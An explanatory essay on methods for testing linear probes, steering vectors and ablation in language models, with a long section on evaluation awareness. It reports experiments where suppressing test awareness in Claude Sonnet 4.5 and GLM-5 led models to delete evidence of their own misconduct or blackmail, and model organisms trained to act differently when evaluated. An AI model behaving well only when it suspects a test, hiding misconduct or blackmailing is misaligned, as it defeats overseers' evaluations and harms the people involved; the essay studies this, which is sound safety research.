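A vocabulary baseline has to use as much of the text as the probe does. In Abdelwahab and colleagues' tests, the average of the model's input vectors over the whole text did nearly as well as the last-token probe, so vocabulary could explain much of the probe's accuracy. The last-token probe scored close to 50% on the input vectors themselves, but this doesn't rule out vocabulary as an explanation, because at that stage the last token's vector contains only that token, which is often a full stop.

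The baseline and the probe could succeed for different reasons, so a good baseline score doesn't prove that the probe relies on vocabulary. Testing this requires examples in which the concept changes but the words stay almost the same, as in the messages about different doses of Tylenol. The baseline also has to be simple. A powerful text classifier could recognise ambition by understanding the sentence, so equal scores wouldn't be evidence that the probe relies on vocabulary.

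Minimal pairs remove topic and length as explanations, along with broader differences such as the command-or-statement confound proposed for refusal, but they can't remove whatever difference decides the label. *Tim Hua's Shortform*, on the AI Alignment Forum, considers a reader's suggestion for studying evaluation awareness, which is to turn each real user query into a closely matching artificial test. Hua guessed that current open-weight models could not yet tell such pairs apart. In practice, he wrote, closely matched pairs look more like "The following is a real scenario" and the same sentence with "fictional". Those sentences differ by only one word, but a model can process that word as a statement about fiction without suspecting a test.

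Testing on a held-out domain rules out a direction that works only for the training topics or templates. It helps most when the new domain separates the label from the suspected confound, as negated statements separate truth from text probability. If the label and the confound agree in every domain, as truth and compliance did in the conversations with allies, adding domains can't separate them. A failure is hard to interpret, because the direction may be wrong, the labels may be wrong, or the model may represent the concept differently in the new domain.

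### The luck in picking the best layer

Researchers often score a direction at every layer and report the highest result, part of which is luck. Suppose a direction has no relation to the label, and the test set has 200 positive and 200 negative examples. Its AUROC averages 0.5, with a standard error of

SE = √[(n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12·n₊·n₋)] = √(401 / 480,000) ≈ 0.029

The highest of 40 independent draws from a bell curve averages 2.16 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard error of 0.029, the best of 40 useless layers would therefore average about 0.5 + 2.16 × 0.029, or 0.56. If the researcher also reverses directions that score below 0.5, the effect is about the same as doubling the number of draws.

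| What the researcher reports | Average AUROC from noise | AUROC that noise exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One layer chosen in advance, fixed sign | 0.500 | 0.548 |
| Best of 40 layers, fixed sign | 0.562 | 0.587 |
| Best of 40 layers, either sign | 0.570 | 0.593 |
| Best of 80 layers, either sign | 0.577 | 0.599 |

Neighbouring layers usually give similar scores, so 40 layers amount to fewer than 40 independent draws, and the true inflation is smaller than this. But researchers may also choose among token positions, prompt formats and extraction methods, and each choice adds draws.

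This matters for some of the published scores on evaluation awareness, which use a test set of this size. In Gemma 2 27B, the largest Gemma model, Manek's best layer had an AUROC of 0.586. With noise alone, the best of 40 layers would exceed about that level one time in twenty, so it's unclear whether the direction detects anything in that model. Most of Manek's other scores are above 0.65, which is too high for the choice of layer to explain.

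Selecting the best layer has a smaller effect on comparisons between models. If every layer of two models had a true AUROC of 0.70, estimated with a standard error of 0.026, the best of 24 independent layers would average 0.751 and the best of 80 would average 0.763. The deeper model would therefore appear better by about 0.01.

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the layer and sign on one set of examples and scoring on another. For example, they could choose using 100 positives and 100 negatives, then test that single choice on the rest. A useless direction would again average 0.5, however many layers they had tried. The standard error would rise to 0.041 because the test set is half the size. The two sets shouldn't share topics or templates, since a direction that scored well by chance on one set would probably also score well on near-copies in the other.

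Another option is to keep all 400 examples for testing. The researcher shuffles the test labels many times, repeats the whole search each time, and compares the best score on the real labels with the best scores on the shuffled labels. This automatically accounts for similarity between layers. Neither method controls for confounds, which are present in both the first and second sets.

### Random directions are easy to beat

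The standard control for steering is a random vector of the same length. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any direction the researcher cares about. If the candidate direction has a stronger effect than the random vector, this shows that the effect takes more than an arbitrary vector of that length, but it doesn't show that the effect depends on this particular concept.

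In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured how much the choice of control matters. They steered Qwen3-14B with a difference-of-means direction meant to reduce sycophancy, and compared it with 960 control directions. Some controls were random directions, some were random mixtures of the eight leading principal components of the activations, and some were difference-of-means directions computed after swapping the positive and negative labels in randomly chosen pairs. Much as Sadeghi and Becker did, they adjusted every direction's strength until it changed the model's predictions on neutral text by about the same amount. The real direction changed the behaviour score by 4.23.

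| Control | Effect exceeded by the top 5% of controls | Controls stronger than the real direction | Range of the middle 90% of cosines with the real direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| Leading components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | −0.55 to 0.57 |
| Labels swapped at random | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | −0.87 to 0.88 |

Even among the random directions, one in twenty had more than half the effect of the real one. The real direction beat the first two kinds of control, but against the third it did not reach the significance threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance.

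That failure is less damaging than it looks, because many of the controls were close to the real direction. All four that beat it had a cosine of at least 0.80 with it. The three agreeing pairs from the discussion of steerability, with differences (4, 3), (4, −3) and (5, 0), show why. There are eight ways to choose their signs, and each gives an average whose cosine with the real direction is at least 0.64 or at most −0.64. When the pairs differ mostly along one line, swapping labels mainly changes the length and sign of the result. Luo and colleagues show that the typical size of the cosine is about

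A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the unit vector along the average difference, and rms is the root mean square. The value was 0.61 for this direction. It doesn't automatically shrink as researchers add pairs, so they should report it alongside the test. Passing this control is strong evidence, while failing it may only mean that the controls contained much of the real direction.

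Luo and colleagues also required the direction to beat the controls on the items it helped least, and it failed this test against all three kinds of control. At least seven of the 128 items moved the wrong way. To check that a direction could pass the full set of tests, they tried one that makes a model continue English text in French. It passed in both models they used.

Directions for other concepts are better controls because they aren't nearly perpendicular to everything the model does, as random vectors are, and they don't contain the target direction by construction. They also set a much stricter test. In Ong and colleagues' experiments, a concept direction's typical side effect on other concepts was about thirty times as large as the effect of a random direction. A direction for thoroughness could therefore easily pass a random-vector test as a direction for another concept.

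The number of controls also limits how small the p-value can be. If the target direction has a larger effect than all m controls, the p-value is 1/(m + 1), the smallest possible. Ten controls can't give a p-value below 0.09. At least 19 are needed to reach 0.05, and 99 to reach 0.01.

Another check is to inject the same direction while asking unrelated questions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers injected concept vectors into Claude Opus 4.1 to see whether it could report them. Because a "yes" might only mean that the vectors had made the model more agreeable, the researchers also injected them while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no". They found no increase in "yes" answers. This rules out a general bias toward agreement, but there could still be a bias limited to questions about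 the model itself.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

So far, these controls have mattered most in safety testing, where developers have tried to suppress evaluation awareness by steering to see whether the model then behaves worse. If it does, the controls are needed to tell whether the awareness had been preventing the worse behaviour or the steering damaged something else.

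Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes the first large experiment of this kind. The researchers used 100 artificial scenarios in which the model could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Without steering, Claude mentioned more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, and it took no misaligned actions.

The researchers selected 14 vectors that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Each of the other four was the difference between the activations at the end of two prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real scenario. They then steered away from each vector at every token.

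All 14 vectors made Claude mention testing less often. The rate of misaligned actions rose to 8–9% with the most effective vectors and was 1–5% or zero with most of the others. As a control, steering with ten random sparse autoencoder features reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions.

Random features are a better control than random vectors because each is a direction that the autoencoder learned from the model's activations. But Anthropic used only ten. If a quarter of all features could cause misaligned actions in these scenarios, a sample of ten would still contain none of them about 6% of the time. Anthropic also compared the best of 14 candidates with these ten controls. If all 24 vectors were equally likely to have the largest effect, that vector would be one of the candidates 58% of the time. The argument therefore depends on the candidates with smaller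 effects as well as on the highest result of 8–9%.

The researchers gave the controls the same length as the other autoencoder features, but they multiplied the four prompt differences by a common factor, which left their lengths unequal. The controls are therefore less informative about those four.

Results also varied between tests. Across 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised the number of misaligned actions from zero to one or a few. Steering had no effect on misaligned actions in a test about financial crime. In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, the strongest vectors increased concerning behaviour much more than the random features did. A version of the model from partway through training was more sensitive to steering. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness accounts for some of the improvement in behaviour during training, and other changes for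 the rest. Even with steering, the final model misbehaved less in the artificial scenarios than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of them.

Anthropic considers two other explanations. The vectors might combine evaluation awareness with something about ethics, although none of the contrasting prompts mentions good or bad behaviour. Steering might also have weakened the model's reasoning. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual for the unsteered model even when it misbehaves.

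The effect changed in later models. Hua reports that similar steering in Claude Opus 4.5 reduced mentions of testing but had little effect on misaligned behaviour. He suggests that different training had made the model rely less on the thought of a test as a reminder to behave well. A reader replied that the vectors might instead affect what the model is willing to say, without removing its unspoken awareness of being tested. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on the next model, discusses an effect on cooperation with misuse and points out that wondering about a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the same suspicion would also protect users outside tests, and removing it would make the model look worse than it is in deployment.

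### The GLM-5 replication

In 2026, the Model Transparency Team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, an open-weight model. Gala Smith describes the results in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*. The team used a blackmail scenario and steered at all layers at once, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4.6. They also tested the model on mathematics and tool use to check that steering hadn't badly damaged it.

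The control vectors were differences between pairs of sentences unrelated to testing or ethics. In one pair, a woman placed a book on either the bottom shelf or the top shelf. Steering toward "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail, while steering toward "top shelf" led to none. With top-shelf steering, the model also often wrote that it was being evaluated. The effect on blackmail was reportedly about as large as that of a vector contrasting evaluation with deployment.

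Smith's article is AI-generated and gives no blackmail rates, so the size of the effect and its uncertainty are unclear. If the description is right, the result seriously weakens any inference from a vector's label to the cause of a change in behaviour. Someone who had tested only the evaluation vector could plausibly have attributed the change to evaluation awareness, but the book vector produced the same pattern, which evaluation awareness doesn't plausibly explain.

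Using a single pair of sentences and steering at every layer may both have contributed. The difference between two sentences includes accidents of wording that would cancel in an average over many pairs, and applying it at every layer gives those accidents many chances to affect the output. When the model is close to a decision, a small accidental component might be enough to change it.

Evaluation awareness may still affect blackmail. The book vector also changed how often GLM-5 said that it was in a test, so it may have affected blackmail by changing the model's awareness. This finding also doesn't show that Anthropic's result was an accident, since the random features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced no misaligned actions. According to Smith, the institute's team still thinks that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real gaming of evaluations, but wants more work before anyone relies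 on them. Effects in GLM-5 sometimes reversed as the steering strength increased, so a test at a single strength is hard to trust. Some vectors reduced both mentions of testing and the misbehaviour that occurred without such mentions.

The natural next step is to steer with vectors from dozens of unrelated contrasts, built in the same way and causing equal disturbance, and see where the evaluation vector ranks among them. The ranking should use the absolute size of each effect, because the book vector worked in both directions.

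A vector can also change behaviour for a reason that its name doesn't suggest. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* describes a direction in Qwen3.6-27B extracted from pairs of prompts, one promising automatic grading and the other human review. Bad behaviour under steering could come from moving toward automatic grading or away from human review. A further test in the post's discussion used a separate direction for human grading. Steering toward the human grader reduced misaligned behaviour with both vectors, which suggests that at least part of the original effect came from moving away from human review. Comparing each side with a third, neutral prompt can separate the two explanations, which subtraction alone can't do.

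### Models whose right answer is known

Researchers can also test steering on a model they have trained to behave differently during evaluation, because they know what it should do when it stops recognising tests. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, researchers trained a model to add type hints (notes stating what kind of data each variable holds) to Python code during evaluation but not in deployment. Steering made the model leave out the hints even when the prompt indicated a test.

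*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. Its model produces a marker when it appears to recognise a test, without otherwise mentioning one. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero on every dataset, while steering vectors were less effective. So if steering hardly changes a model's behaviour, the model may still be recognising the test. Telling the model that it was deployed did much less than telling it that it was not being evaluated. The two statements differ in meaning, because developers can evaluate a deployed model.

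Steering can also change the wrong behaviour. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), researchers steered with the average difference between 16 evaluation prompts and 16 matching deployment prompts. Refusals fell significantly (p < 0.0001), but mentions of testing did not (p = 0.073). Changing selected neurons reduced those mentions far more at similar refusal rates. The p-values don't compare the sizes of the two effects, but a direction that clearly changes refusal and may not change evaluation awareness is a poor tool for studying evaluation awareness. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the effect of test awareness on safety-related behaviour differs between models, so success on one model doesn't validate the method for another.

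### Affecting behaviour and normally controlling it

Even a steering effect that beats every control shows only that a direction can affect behaviour. Suppose a model's tendency to misbehave is 2a + b, where a and b are scores along two perpendicular directions. In ordinary text, a has a standard deviation of 1 and b has one of 0.05. Adding 4 to b, which is 80 times its standard deviation, raises the tendency by 4, so steering with b looks highly effective. Yet b accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation in the tendency in ordinary text.

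Researchers can address this either by keeping the push within the range that the scores cover naturally, or by leaving the model unchanged and checking whether its natural scores predict its behaviour.

Anthropic tested whether four evaluation features predicted misaligned actions in the earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version mentioned testing too often to give enough responses that didn't. The researchers collected ten responses to each of 100 scenarios and measured how active the features were. Among responses that didn't mention testing, the features predicted misaligned actions better than chance, but only weakly. Their activity on the prompts alone predicted even less. So these features explain at most a small part of why the model misbehaved on some occasions and not others, although the steering results alone might suggest a much larger role.

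A direction that reads a concept correctly can have the opposite effect when used for steering. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied difference-of-means vectors for the outputs of individual attention heads, in three models and for five concepts. Some vectors separated the examples well but consistently suppressed the concept when added. One such vector for myopia (short-sighted choices) made Olmo 3 7B less myopic. Tan and colleagues found that steering went the wrong way on some questions, but this reversal held on average across inputs.

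Torop and colleagues could often spot these vectors without generating any text. They steered one head and checked whether scores rose or fell in later heads that detect the concept. When the scores fell, they reversed the vector's sign, which improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. They studied single heads, so such vectors may be less common in the residual stream, where most researchers extract their directions. However, Galeone and colleagues' direction for real and invented entities behaved somewhat similarly.

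### What ablation and erasure add

Ablation removes something the model already has, so it comes closer than steering to testing what the model normally uses. If behaviour changes, the model may have relied on the direction, or the ablation may have damaged something else.

Some of that damage is avoidable. Suppose activations score 11 along a direction when the concept is present and 9 when it's absent. Ordinary ablation sets both scores to zero, which moves every activation about 10 units to remove a difference of 2. The result may be unlike anything that later layers normally receive. Setting both scores to their average, m = 10, removes the same difference and moves each activation by only 1:

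h′ = h − (h·u)u + m·u

A random direction is a weak control for ablation, as in Leung's refusal experiment. A fairer control is to remove the direction for an unrelated concept, chosen so that activations vary about as much along it as along the direction being tested. The researcher should also test the ablated model's unrelated abilities, because a model that can no longer write coherent text will also stop refusing.

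A model may use a direction even if ablating it doesn't change behaviour, because another direction may be enough to produce the same behaviour. Suppose a model refuses when its score on either of two directions is above 1, and a harmful request scores 2 on both. Ablating either direction alone leaves the refusal intact, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that the model used neither. Ablating both stops the refusal. The 11 refusal directions that Joad and colleagues found may have behaved somewhat like this, since removing a single category's direction often left most refusals in place.

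Concept erasure with LEACE closes one of these gaps, because behaviour that remains after erasure can't depend on linear information about the label in the edited activations. The model could still use nonlinear information, or copy the information from tokens and layers that the researcher didn't edit.

Erasing a concept also removes some information about any confound that predicts its label, so a drop in performance could come from losing either the concept or the confound. A useful control is to erase a different label from the same activations and compare the drops in performance.

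### The least evidence for each claim

To claim that a concept can be read from a model's activations, a researcher needs to test the probe on new examples, after choosing the layer and sign on other data. The score should clearly beat that of a simple classifier given the same text, or come from minimal pairs in which no obvious word reveals the label. A test with shuffled labels is also useful for catching programming errors and excess probe capacity, but it can't replace these checks.

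To claim that a direction transfers, the researcher has to fix the direction, layer and sign before looking at the new domain, and also the threshold if the direction will serve as a monitor. At least one test domain should reverse or remove the most likely confound. Training a new probe on that domain also helps, because a low score from the old direction is weak evidence against transfer if no probe can do better there.

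The claim that the model uses the direction requires three results:

- Natural scores along the direction predict the behaviour among prompts that are otherwise similar.
- Ablation within the normal range of scores changes the behaviour more than ablating comparable directions for unrelated concepts does.
- Unrelated abilities survive the ablation.

Steering is useful for finding candidate directions and controlling a model, but it isn't on this list. The evaluation-awareness vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 weakly meet the first condition. Anthropic steered the model away from the vectors by a chosen amount but did not remove its natural scores along them, so the second condition is untested.
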